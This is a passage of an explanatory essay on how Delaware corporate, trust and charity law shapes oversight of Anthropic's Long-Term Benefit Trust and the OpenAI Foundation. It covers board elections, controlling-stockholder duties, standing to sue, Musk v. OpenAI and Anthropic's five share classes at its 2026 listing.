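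A contract to nominate directors is weaker than a special class of shares that can elect them. The company promises to put candidates chosen by the trust or nonprofit on the ballot, but the other stockholders can still reject them. Stockholders can strengthen the arrangement by agreeing in writing to vote for those candidates, though the agreement binds only those who sign it.

Contracts that give a stockholder power over the board have also faced legal challenges. In *West Palm Beach Firefighters v. Moelis*, a case about an agreement between an investment bank and its founder, Vice Chancellor Laster of the Court of Chancery wrote that the statute prevails when it conflicts with market practice. The statute leaves management to the board unless the Code or the charter provides otherwise. That exception covers rights in the charter but not those in a private contract. Delaware's legislature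 has since changed the Code to allow many such contracts, so the ruling is now mainly of historical interest.

### From a class vote to a new chief executive

A class holder that wants a new chief executive has to act through the directors it elects. That takes several steps, and most of them can fail.

Suppose five trustees hold a class share that elects four of a company's seven directors. The chief executive holds one of the other three seats, and the trustees want someone else to run the company.

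1. **The trustees agree among themselves.** By default, when several trustees hold a share together, a majority of those who vote decides. Four trustees could split two against two. Each pair could then cast half of the share's vote, or a trustee could ask the Court of Chancery to appoint another person to break the tie. The trust's own rules can replace these defaults if the company's secretary has a copy.

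2. **They raise the matter with the four directors.** If the directors already have doubts about the chief executive, they may agree, and the trustees need not remove anyone. They may also know something that changes the trustees' minds.

3. **If the directors refuse, the trustees remove them and elect others.** With a written consent, this can take an afternoon once the trustees have found candidates, but finding them may take much longer. The new directors must be willing to join a board in the middle of a dispute and able to judge a complicated company quickly. If the charter bars written consents or the board is staggered, the trustees may have to wait for a meeting or prove cause.

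4. **The new directors take their seats.** The old ones may insist that they still hold office, as VAALCO's board did. Any stockholder or director can ask the Court of Chancery to decide who the lawful directors are, and until it rules, employees and banks may not know whose instructions to follow.

5. **The board meets and votes to dismiss the chief executive.** It can't do this on paper, because directors can act without a meeting only if every one of them consents, and here that includes the chief executive. By default, a majority of the total number of directors must attend, which means four out of seven. Four class directors can hold the meeting alone. If one of them resigns or stays away, the chief executive and his two allies can block the vote by staying away too. The charter or bylaws may also demand more than a simple majority.

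6. **The board appoints a successor.** The bylaws may set out how. The former chief executive keeps his seat as a director, since directors cannot remove one another. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* cites a 2010 case, *Kurtz v. Holbrook*, in which the Court of Chancery struck down a proposed bylaw that would have shrunk the board. Only the stockholders who elect that seat can remove him without cause.

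A single vacancy can stall the fifth step. In October 2026, before Anthropic's listing, one of the Trust's four board seats was empty, leaving three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by other stockholders. loops reports that the chief executive broke ties under the charter then in force.

The sixth step would also be awkward at Anthropic, where a new chief executive could have to answer to a board that included the old one. If the board dismissed Dario Amodei as chief executive, he could remain a director for as long as the founders wanted, because their Class F share has 50.1% of the votes for the seats that the Trust does not fill.

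The trustees also need evidence before they start. As stockholders, they can demand to see board minutes and the materials that directors received, even if they hold only one share. The request must serve a purpose related to their interest as stockholders, and they must describe the records they want with "reasonable particularity". The right to inspect records is therefore much more useful to trustees who have heard about a specific safety report than to trustees who don't know it exists. Directors can inspect records more freely, for any purpose reasonably related to their position, so the new directors may discover that the trustees were wrong about the chief executive, in which case they could keep him.

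### Why the holder can replace directors but not instruct them

Directors owe their duties to the corporation and all its stockholders, and owe no special duty to the stockholder who elected them. Suppose the trustees call the four class directors and tell them to cancel the release of a new model. The directors should listen, because the trustees may have good reasons. But if they cancel the release only because the trustees told them to, they have not made the informed decision that their duties require.

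If the directors refuse, the trustees can remove them without cause and elect people who are more likely to cancel the release. Because directors who want to stay on the board know this, the power to remove them at will can come close to a power to give them orders. TheWrap made a related point about Anthropic, that directors "won't easily forget those who nominated them".

Replacing directors is still a clumsy way to decide a single question, such as whether to stop a release. The new directors have to study the release for themselves, and they may reach the same conclusion as the old ones. Trustees who replaced the board every time they disagreed with it would soon struggle to find good candidates. The power to elect and remove directors suits a purpose body that wants to choose who makes decisions over several years much better than one that wants to stop a particular release within days.

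Delaware law lets companies avoid this limit. The Delaware Code leaves management to the board "except as may be otherwise provided" in the Code or the charter. A charter could let a purpose body dismiss the chief executive directly, or require the body's approval before the company released certain models. The body would then take on the board's duties along with its powers. Anthropic instead gave the Trust influence over who serves on the board and left these decisions to the board.

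### When the holder counts as a controlling stockholder

Delaware courts have long held that a controlling stockholder owes fiduciary duties to the corporation and its other stockholders. Above all, it may not use its control to enrich itself at their expense. Delaware rewrote section 144 of the Code in 2025 to define who counts. A stockholder is now a controlling stockholder if it meets any of three tests:

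- It controls most of the votes in general elections of directors, or in the election of directors who together have a majority of the board's votes.
- It has a right, by contract or otherwise, to have people of its choice elected to a majority of the board.
- It controls at least a third of the votes and has enough authority over management to give it the same power as a majority holder.

None of the tests for a controlling stockholder requires an economic stake. A trust or nonprofit meets the first test if it holds a single special-class share that elects four of seven directors. Anthropic's Trust and the OpenAI Foundation therefore both appear to be controlling stockholders. The company that holds Anthropic's Class F share also appears to be one because it has most of the votes in general elections, so Anthropic may have two controlling stockholders. Nasdaq's "controlled company" label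 determines which listing rules a company may skip and does not create a controlling stockholder's duties.

Section 144 deals mainly with controlling stockholder transactions, which are deals between the company and its controlling stockholder, or acts that give that stockholder a financial or other benefit that the rest do not share. It is hard to see what private benefit trustees with no money at stake would receive from replacing a reckless chief executive. A stockholder might argue that the trustees had advanced their own purpose at other people's expense, and that this counts as an "other" benefit. The argument looks weak in a PBC, because its charter already commits the company to a public benefit, but the statute does not rule it out.

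The OpenAI Foundation is more likely to face the problem because it owns a large economic stake. If OpenAI's commercial company gave the Foundation extra shares or bought something from it, other stockholders could reasonably ask whether the price was fair.

Before 2025, judges decided case by case who was a controlling stockholder, and sometimes ruled that someone with far less than half of the votes had control. They also reviewed deals with controlling stockholders strictly. After a 2024 Delaware Supreme Court ruling about the dating company Match Group, a company could avoid a full review of such a deal's fairness only if an independent committee and a majority of the other stockholders had both approved the deal.

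Under the amended section, either approval is enough for most deals. The committee must have at least two disinterested directors and the power to negotiate and reject the deal, and it must act in good faith and without gross negligence. The stockholders' vote must be informed and uncoerced, and the deal's terms must make it conditional on their approval by the time they are asked to vote. A company still needs both approvals for a deal that takes it private by buying out the other stockholders. A court can still uphold a deal that has neither approval if it finds the deal fair.

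Choosing committee members is difficult when a purpose body appoints every director. At OpenAI, any committee reviewing a deal with the Foundation would consist of the Foundation's appointees. Under the amended section, the fact that an interested party helped choose a director is not by itself evidence that the director is biased. This makes such a committee possible, but directors who also sit on the Foundation's board would find it harder to show that they were disinterested.

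The amendment also ends controlling stockholders' liability in damages for carelessness, though they can still owe damages for disloyalty, bad faith, deliberate wrongdoing or an improper personal benefit. If trustees elected an incompetent board after barely reading the candidates' résumés, the other stockholders could not recover their losses by suing the trustees as controlling stockholders. Trustees therefore face less legal risk when they use their power, but they also have one less reason to use it carefully.

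Courts can still block measures that a board adopts to prevent changes in its own membership. This could protect a class holder if its directors, expecting to be removed, tried to add seats to the board or give themselves the power to choose their own replacements.

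## Trusts, charities and who can enforce their purpose

A charter can let one share elect most of a board, but the duty to use that share for a purpose comes from trust law or charity law. That duty binds the holder and does not pass to a new owner with the share. Anthropic's prospectus addresses this case. According to The Standard, if someone with no obligation to the mission acquired the Class T stock, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, but the new holder could choose those directors for any reason.

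A duty also has little effect unless someone can sue when the holder neglects it. Lawyers call the right to bring such a claim standing, and the legal forms that can hold voting shares differ mainly in who has it.

### Why trusts needed beneficiaries

The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust might be the children of the person who set it up. If the trustees steal the money or forget to invest it, a child can sue. English judges came to hold that a trust is valid only if someone can enforce it. In *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), a woman had left property to the bishop to spend on "objects of benevolence and liberality" of his choice. Those purposes were broader than charity, and nobody had the right to sue if he spent the money badly. The court held that the trust failed, and the property went to her relatives.

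*Re Astor's Settlement Trusts* (1952) is closer to Anthropic's arrangement. Viscount Astor had put nearly all the shares of the company that owned The Observer, a British newspaper, into a trust. Its purposes included good understanding between nations and the independence of newspapers. The court held the trust invalid because its purposes were too vague and nobody could enforce them.

Charities were exempt from the rule because an attorney general could sue on the public's behalf. Judges also tolerated trusts to look after a grave or a pet, but left it to the trustee's conscience whether to carry them out.

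### What Delaware permits

Delaware's legislature has come close to making these exceptions a general rule. The Delaware Code's *Trust for care of an animal* (2006) validates a trust for animals that are alive when their owner dies, and the trust ends when the last of them dies. The current text of section 3556 of the same title, reproduced by Counsel Stack, is much broader. It validates a trust for any declared purpose that is not impossible to achieve, even if the purpose is not charitable and no identifiable person benefits.

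The statute deals with the old objection by letting the trust's terms name somebody to enforce the purpose. If they name nobody, or the last such person stops serving, the Court of Chancery can appoint someone. The Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020) already allowed this, and the trust company Northern Trust explains that a later amendment gave the person the title "enforcer". An enforcer owes fiduciary duties unless the trust's terms say otherwise. The terms can also give one person exclusive standing to enforce the purpose.

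Morley and his co-authors describe Anthropic's Trust as a common law trust that relies on this section. Delaware also offers a statutory trust, a separate legal entity created by filing a certificate with the state. A common law trust needs no certificate because it is only a relationship between trustees and the property they hold. Anthropic's trustees hold the Class T stock themselves. Morley and his co-authors say the Trust also has an administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution with narrow powers, to ensure that Delaware's law and courts govern the Trust. Delaware lets a trust hold shares indefinitely, while many US states limit how long a noncharitable purpose trust can last, often to 21 years.

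A charitable trust would have suited Anthropic less well, because a charity must serve only charitable purposes. Anthropic's trustees must ensure that the company combines its pursuit of profit with its mission, and a purpose that includes profit for investors is hard to call charitable.

The Delaware Code's *Administrative Provisions* also let a trust's terms restrict or eliminate trustees' duties, their liability and the grounds for removing them. The only firm limit is wilful misconduct. No trust can excuse it or stop a court from removing a trustee for it, but the Code defines it narrowly, as malicious conduct or conduct "designed to defraud or seek an unconscionable advantage". Recklessness does not count, so a trustee who never opened a safety report might be negligent or reckless without committing wilful misconduct. If Anthropic's unpublished trust agreement goes as far as Delaware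 allows, a court could not hold that trustee liable or remove them for this neglect.

The trust's purpose is better protected than the standard of conduct. A court can rewrite the purpose only if it has become unlawful or the trust no longer serves any purpose. Even then, the Delaware Code (2023) requires the Court of Chancery to direct the property consistently with what the trust's creator wanted, subject to the trust's own terms.

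### The charitable nonprofit corporation

A charitable nonprofit corporation must use its assets for its charitable purpose. Because the public as a whole benefits, the state attorney general enforces that purpose. An attorney general can investigate, demand records and ask a court to remove directors, recover misused assets or block a transaction. The attorneys general of Delaware and California both oversee the OpenAI Foundation, because it is incorporated in Delaware and operates in California.

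In return for exempting a charity from income tax, federal law also bars it from passing any of its earnings to insiders or campaigning for political candidates, and limits its lobbying. Most charities must file a public annual return that lists directors' names and pay and describes some dealings with insiders.

Under tax law, charities that depend on a few donors generally count as private foundations, and a private foundation and its insiders together can normally hold no more than 20% of a company's voting stock. Treasury regulations normally measure voting stock by its power to elect directors, so a special share that elected the whole board would probably put a private foundation far over the limit, even if the share paid nothing. A charity that wants to hold such a share therefore needs to qualify as a public charity, usually by drawing support from many donors.

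A noncharitable purpose trust avoids these limits because it doesn't claim the tax exemption. If its only asset is a share that pays no dividends, it has almost no taxable income anyway.

| | Private trust for named people | Delaware purpose trust | Charitable nonprofit corporation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints successors? | Whoever the trust's terms name, or else a court | Whoever the trust's terms name, or else a court; at Anthropic, the sitting trustees | Usually the sitting directors, unless the nonprofit has members who vote |
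| Who can sue? | The beneficiaries | The trust's creator and any enforcer; at Anthropic, the company and some stockholders | The attorney general and fellow directors; sometimes members, donors or others with a special interest |
| What must it disclose? | Information to beneficiaries, unless the terms restrict it; nothing routine to the public | Nothing routine to the public | An annual tax return that anyone can read |
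| What does tax law restrict? | No special limit on controlling a company; no exemption from income tax | No special limit on controlling a company; no exemption from income tax | Private gain, campaigning and lobbying; for private foundations, also large holdings of voting stock |

Purpose trusts and nonprofits can both let the people in charge choose their successors, and a court has little reason to interfere if they follow the prescribed steps. Suppose all five trustees have grown close to the company's managers and replace a departing colleague with a like-minded friend. If the trust's terms require only that the trustees consult the company and then vote, they have complied. Anthropic (2026) described selection as consultation followed by a vote when it announced a new trustee in January.

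Delaware law allows a less closed process. Under a Delaware statute, a trust's terms may let a "protector" remove trustees and appoint new ones. A university or a panel of retired judges could fill that role. Morley and colleagues mention no protector at Anthropic.

### Who can make a passive trust act

Suppose the trustees reelect the same directors every year without asking questions, and those directors approve every release that managers propose. Someone who wanted a court to intervene would first look for a person with standing to sue.

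At Anthropic, the company itself or a group of long-standing stockholders with a large enough stake can enforce the Trust's purpose. Morley and colleagues do not say how large the stake must be or how long the group must have held it. The arrangement looks backwards, because the Trust exists to oversee Anthropic's board, yet Anthropic can take the Trust to court. Even a weak lawsuit takes up trustees' time and money, and the company has far more of both. Critics already doubted how independent the Trust was. The AI Lab Watch post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complains that Anthropic has never publicly demonstrated that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

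Anthropic's right to sue the trustees has a reasonable defense. If nobody could sue, the trustees, like the Bishop of Durham, would have a duty that bound only their consciences. The Delaware Code also lets the creator of a purpose trust sue to enforce it, so Anthropic, if it counts as the creator, would have had this right anyway. The company wins only if the trustees have broken the trust's terms, so trustees who dismiss a director for good reasons connected to the mission should have little to fear. The stockholders' separate power to amend the trust agreement is a more serious threat to them.

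The bigger problem is that neither the company nor its stockholders have much reason to sue trustees for doing too little. A company's board normally decides whether the company sues, and the Trust elects most of Anthropic's board. Directors would have to sue the people who can remove them, claiming that those people had supervised them too loosely. According to the Harvard Law Review article, stockholders are unlikely to sue over a dangerous but profitable strategy, and long-term holders of large stakes, such as the founders and early investors, stand to gain the most from one. Someone who bought shares at the November 2026 listing to hold the trustees to the mission would have to wait out the holding period, and might never own enough to sue.

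If the company and these stockholders count as enforcers under the current statute, they owe a fiduciary duty when they enforce the Trust, unless the agreement says otherwise. That duty could stop them from suing merely to protect profits, but using it to force them to sue would be much harder.

Outsiders' only possible recourse is to ask the Court of Chancery to appoint or remove an enforcer. Anyone with an interest in the trust's purpose "other than a general public interest" can do this, unless the trust's terms rule it out. If a trust maintains a village hall, for example, the villagers would qualify. The Anthropic Trust's purpose is to benefit humanity, so very few people have more than a general interest in it. A company that had suffered a cyberattack carried out with Claude would have a better argument than most, but the trust agreement may rule this out by giving Anthropic and its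 stockholders exclusive standing.

A dissenting trustee may be the most realistic plaintiff, since trust law generally lets one trustee sue the others for a breach of trust, and that trustee would know what the others had ignored. But the trustee's term lasts one year, and the colleagues being sued would decide whether to renew it.

Even a plaintiff entitled to sue would face a hard case, because courts rarely replace a trustee's judgment with their own. They step in when trustees act in bad faith or fail to exercise any judgment, so the clearest case would be one where the Trust left a board seat empty for years. Trustees who reelected everyone after a ten-minute discussion would be much harder to challenge, because they had at least made a decision.

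If trustees fail because managers have captured them, rather than through laziness, the managers might be liable too. The Delaware Code's *Liability of Trustees and Rights of Persons Dealing With Trustee* defines "trustee" to include people whom trustees must consult before using their powers. Read literally, this could make Anthropic's directors and chief executive liable for a breach they took part in, because the trustees must consult them about new trustees. But the trust's terms might limit this liability, and someone with standing would still have to sue.

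Anthropic could fix much of this without a change in the law. It could name an independent enforcer who has a budget, access to the Trust's records and no stake in the company. Somebody would have to choose the enforcer, who could also become passive. But unlike the stockholders, the enforcer would not make money from the trustees' silence.

### Suing the directors instead

A stockholder who can't sue the trustees may be able to sue the directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit. Under Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares can bring these suits. For a listed company, stock worth $2 million is enough if that is less than 2%.

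Anthropic's listing therefore changed who can sue. At the company's $965 billion valuation earlier in 2026, 2% of the stock was worth about $19 billion, so only the founders and the largest investors could have come close. At the $1.5 trillion expected for the listing, $2 million of stock is roughly one 750,000th of the company, which a small foundation or a few wealthy critics could afford. While OpenAI remains private, its stockholders still need the full 2%, worth billions of dollars.

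The Trust holds one Class T share with no economic rights, which is far less than 2% of the stock and is unlikely to have a market value of $2 million. Under this rule, it apparently can't bring the suit unless other stockholders join it, even though Anthropic created it to look after the company's mission. It has to replace the directors instead. The OpenAI Foundation's economic stake is large enough for it to sue alone.

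Stockholders who own enough shares to sue must still overcome the lenient test for directors' balancing decisions. This is harder because, under the statute, owning stock in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. The statute also generally protects directors without a conflict from paying damages for a failure to balance, so stockholders would mostly be asking a court to stop or reverse a decision.

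They would also struggle to show what a proper balance looks like. A PBC must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but by default its own board picks the standards. Experts told Boston 25 News that Anthropic's structure gives it wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. There are few precedents. The other listed PBCs, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are much smaller and don't make a technology that some people say might kill billions.

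Delaware doesn't let members of the public bring these suits because directors would then owe an enforceable duty to everyone their company affects. A patient who wanted a new model released for medical research and a neighbor who feared it could both sue over the same decision. Few founders would choose a legal form that exposed them to such suits. People whom a company injures can still sue under ordinary law, but usually only after the injury.

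Attorneys general do not enforce a PBC's purpose as they do a charity's, because a PBC is a business and its assets are not charitable assets. Delaware's attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke the charter of any corporation that abuses its powers, but a state seems very unlikely to abolish a trillion-dollar company because its directors gave the public interest too little weight. The Trust also appears to fall outside ordinary charity enforcement, since its lawyers' reliance on section 3556 suggests that it is noncharitable.

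### Attorneys general and *Musk v. OpenAI*

An attorney general can enforce a charity's purpose without owning stock or getting the charity's permission, which makes charity law a stronger check on the OpenAI Foundation than anything the public has at Anthropic. But an attorney general may choose not to act. The office has few lawyers for the many charities in its state, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware are elected, so they may hesitate to confront a company that brings in jobs and tax revenue. If an attorney general declines to sue, the public usually can't sue instead, although California lets a private person bring some cases in the attorney general's name with the attorney general's permission.

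Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's purpose himself, and he had a better claim to a hearing than most people. He helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million through an intermediary before leaving its board in 2018, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). He sued in 2024, arguing that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had in effect stolen a charity by building a business on top of it. He sought $150 billion in damages and wanted the court to remove Altman and unwind the 2025 restructuring, according to the Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

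Two of Musk's claims were for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The trust claim depended on whether he had given his money on terms that limited its use. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyers said his donations came with no conditions. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the federal court in Oakland let the case go to trial, so she did not treat a donor's suit as hopeless from the start.

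The trial ended on May 18, 2026, without a decision on whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. After deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, so the final decision was the judge's, and she immediately adopted it and dismissed all his claims. According to the verdict form, the jurors answered only questions about timing. The case therefore does not firmly settle whether other donors have standing, and neither side can cite it as a ruling on what OpenAI's founders promised.

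The time limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk said he understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023. OpenAI replied that someone so closely involved in its early years should have known much sooner. The jurors found that any harm had occurred before the cut-off dates, which International Business Times gives as August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021 for the three counts.

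Time limits on lawsuits work better for a theft than for a gradual change of purpose. If a nonprofit takes on one investor, then a larger one, then a new corporate structure, donors may never have an obvious moment to sue. They may have too little evidence of a breach at the first step, and the deadline may have passed by the last.

The case also shows why courts restrict standing. Musk had started a rival company, xAI, in 2023, and OpenAI's lead lawyer called the suit a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Suing to enforce a charity's purpose is expensive and earns nothing for a plaintiff with no other interest in the outcome, so the people most willing to pay for it may have other motives. A rival can still be right about a breach, and the jury did not decide whether there was one.

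Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The dismissal stands unless that court reverses it.

The dismissal does not bind the attorneys general, who were not parties to the case. California also gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, whereas Musk had three. Both attorneys general could have challenged OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 but accepted it in return for commitments from the company. They are unlikely to challenge the new arrangement as a whole, because they helped shape it, but they can go to court if OpenAI breaks those commitments.

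## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic planned from its first year to let outsiders choose some of its directors. The documents for its 2021 Series A funding round provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would not elect its first director until 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic and its lawyers looked for weaknesses in the design and turned the committee into the Trust. When the company closed its Series C round in 2023, it amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the Trust could hold.

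At the same time, investors who bought stock in the Series C round or later gained the right to elect one director to a new seat, so that the board would always include someone who represented them. That seat does not appear to have survived the 2026 listing.

### How the Trust reached a majority and lost it

The Trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or as Anthropic raised more money, and the company promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years, by 2027. Anthropic said it was going slowly because the design was an experiment that might need correcting, and because a young company often works best when few people have to agree. It said checks would matter more once the company was mature and its decisions affected more people.

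The Trust chose its first director, Jay Kreps, in May 2024. Kreps ran the data software company Confluent, according to Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* suggested that the election may have been late. The 2021 plan had pointed to a first election in 2023, but Anthropic's announcement of the Trust gave no dates for the separate milestones, so outsiders could not check whether the Trust was on schedule.

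The Trust appointed the second director, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, in May 2025, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, joined the board in February 2026, and Anthropic did not say who had appointed him. On April 14, 2026, the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees now made up a majority of the board.

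The board had grown to seven seats by then, so a majority meant four directors. R&D World's *Anthropic’s oversight trust just hit majority control* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had publicly credited the Trust with only three. Later, loops worked out that Liddell must be the fourth, because common stockholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei and investors had apparently elected Yasmin Razavi. It is odd that outsiders had to infer this, since choosing directors is the Trust's main power.

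Anthropic therefore kept its promise about a year early, but the majority lasted only about a month. Kreps resigned in May 2026, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and the Trust had not replaced him by October 7, according to loops. The Trust still had the right to fill four of the seven seats, but it had chosen only three of the six serving directors.

Earlier versions of the charter also required either 61% of the directors or the investors' director to approve matters listed in a confidential agreement. Three directors out of five make 60%, and four out of seven make 57%, so the Trust's directors could not have approved those matters by themselves. The charter in force in October 2026 no longer contained this rule.

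### The trustees

At least nine people have served as trustees, including the original five.

| Trustee | Background | Time on the Trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; formerly at the charity evaluator GiveWell | Since 2023 |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation | From 2023; left before April 2026 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | From 2023; left before April 2026 |
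| Kanika Bahl | Runs Evidence Action, a global health charity | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Zachary Robinson | Ran Effective Ventures US, then the Centre for Effective Altruism | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | Since 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former justice of the California Supreme Court | From January 2026; left by October 2026 |
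| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the US Federal Reserve | Since July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard physicist and former dean of science | Since October 2026 |

The Trust is supposed to have five trustees but has often had fewer. R&D World counted three in April 2026: Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar. If the default rule for co-owners of a share applied, two of them could have chosen the director who gave the Trust's appointees a majority of the board. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic still planned to add a fifth trustee, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*. By October Cuéllar had left, and Stubbs filled one of two vacancies, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*.

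So when Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, the Trust had four trustees, an even number that can split two against two.

Trustees can leave easily because their terms last one year. They receive no salary from Anthropic and own none of its stock, according to R&D World, so a busy trustee has little reason to stay. Shah is the only trustee whose experience of the company goes back to the Trust's first year. A new trustee who wants to know why the Trust chose a particular director may have to ask him or Anthropic.

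### What the Trust hears about

According to loops, Anthropic must notify the Trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable AI model or a majority of the company's shares. Either transfer could give control of Anthropic's technology to someone the Trust does not oversee.

If Anthropic tells the trustees that it plans to transfer a powerful model to another company, that notice does not give the Trust a veto. The trustees can try to persuade the directors to stop the transfer, or replace directors who won't. They need time to study the plan and, if necessary, find new directors, so a month's notice would be far more useful than two days'.

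Anthropic says the Trust also advises the board and the company's leaders on how to get the most benefit from advanced AI and reduce its risks. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* mentions advice on major decisions about AI risks and effects on society. Trustees can raise a concern this way without threatening anyone's seat, and managers may speak more openly when trustees are advising rather than judging them. But Anthropic's leaders can ignore the advice. If the trustees give it in private, the public can't tell whether they objected to a decision or approved of it.

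The trustees also consult the company when choosing a new trustee. They can reject its views, but a candidate whom the chief executive strongly dislikes would start at a disadvantage.

For three years, outsiders knew these rules mainly from summaries by Anthropic and its lawyers. On October 7, 2026, loops called for the company to publish the trust agreement. Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements with its prospectus 19 days later, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Stockholders can now read in the trust agreement what trustees may own and who can sue them.

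### Five classes of stock

Anthropic became a listed company on November 19, 2026, on the Nasdaq exchange. Its prospectus divides the company's common stock into five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but together no more than 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | The founders' company, which has the only share | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of three directors | None |
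| T | The Trust, which has the only share | Elects and removes four directors of seven, with a condition on one of them | None |
| Anthropic's N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

Anthropic's Class N stock lets the company raise money from its suppliers without giving them votes. Amazon and Google sell Anthropic computing power, and a supplier with votes could use them to win better contracts. If a supplier sells its Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, the shares generally convert to Class A shares, which carry votes. Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg,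 2026).

Employees receive Class E almost entirely in proportion to the stock they pledge to charity, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi. Rijo reports that they lose it if they go to work for a competitor. Class E votes matter because the employees and the founders together can overrule the Trust.

The seven founders hold the Class F share through a company called Founder LLC. Each founder has one vote, so any four can direct 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Lichtenberg reports that if most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. If Class A holders favored one candidate for director by 60% to 40%, the Class F votes would also split 60% to 40%, and the other stockholders would in effect decide.

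The founders hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares, counting certain stock options. That is roughly a tenth of the company, since 5% is about 847 million shares, but the Class F share gives them a majority of the votes. According to the prospectus, Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote.

The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, but Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% and still vote in Founder LLC. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under irrevocable proxies, according to Rijo. A founder loses their vote in Founder LLC if they leave Anthropic, die or sell too many shares, or if the other founders remove them for "cause", according to The Straits Times.

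Founder control is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Most such companies give founders control of the whole board, but Anthropic's founders control the election of three directors: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and a third whom the draft prospectus had not named in September.

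Investors apparently lost this third seat. Before the listing, holders of preferred stock, the kind that venture investors usually buy, elected one director by themselves. Under the new terms, Class F and Class A stockholders elect all three directors whom the Trust doesn't choose, and the founders have most of those votes. The Trust's share of the board stayed the same, and the founders gained the seat that Anthropic had created for investors in 2023.

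### The condition on the Trust's fourth seat

The Trust appears to choose only three of its four directors freely. It nominates the fourth, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewrite of an Associated Press report. The founders will probably control that committee, according to the same article.

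A rewritten news report is weak evidence for such an important condition, but two other sources are consistent with it. One, thezvi's detailed review of the prospectus, describes one of the Trust's seats as "trickier" than the rest. The other, the prospectus's cover page, states that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors, which leaves room for an exception.

If the report is right, the Trust can replace only three of the seven directors, a minority, whenever it wants. Suppose the trustees want a new chief executive and the founders want to keep the current one. Each side can fill three seats with people who share its view, which leaves the deciding vote to the fourth Trust director. That director would also be the hardest to remove, because the trustees need the committee's agreement and the founders can't vote out a director who holds a Class T seat.

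A fourth director whom both sides accepted might stop a small group from abruptly dismissing a chief executive, as OpenAI's board did in 2023, and might also resist the founders when they were wrong. But the Trust has more at risk, because it needs that director's vote to change anything against the founders' wishes, while the founders often need only to keep things as they are.

Anthropic qualifies for a "controlled company" exemption because of the Trust's majority, and it is using that exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee, according to a Reuters report that KSL carried. This allows a founder to help decide who fills one of the Trust's own seats. Anthropic does not use the exemption for its audit and compensation committees, which consist entirely of independent directors, according to Financial Express.

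### What the empty seat could change

Kreps's resignation left the board with three Trust directors and three others. According to loops, the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie between them if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. Dario Amodei could therefore break ties on most questions.

The effect depends on what the board is voting on. The table covers the case where all the Trust's directors vote one way and all the other directors vote the opposite way.

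| Proposal | Four Trust directors | Three Trust directors; chief executive breaks ties | Three Trust directors; nobody breaks ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Trust's directors propose delaying a new model | Passes, 4 to 3 | Fails | Fails |
| The other directors propose transferring a powerful model to a partner | Fails, 3 to 4 | Passes | Fails |
| The Trust's directors propose dismissing the chief executive | Passes, 4 to 3 | Fails | Fails |

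When a seat is empty, the Trust's directors can no longer push a decision through, even if nobody breaks ties, because a tied proposal fails. If the founders' side breaks ties, the Trust's directors can't block a decision either. In the second row, the founders' side goes from losing by one vote to winning, although no director has changed their mind.

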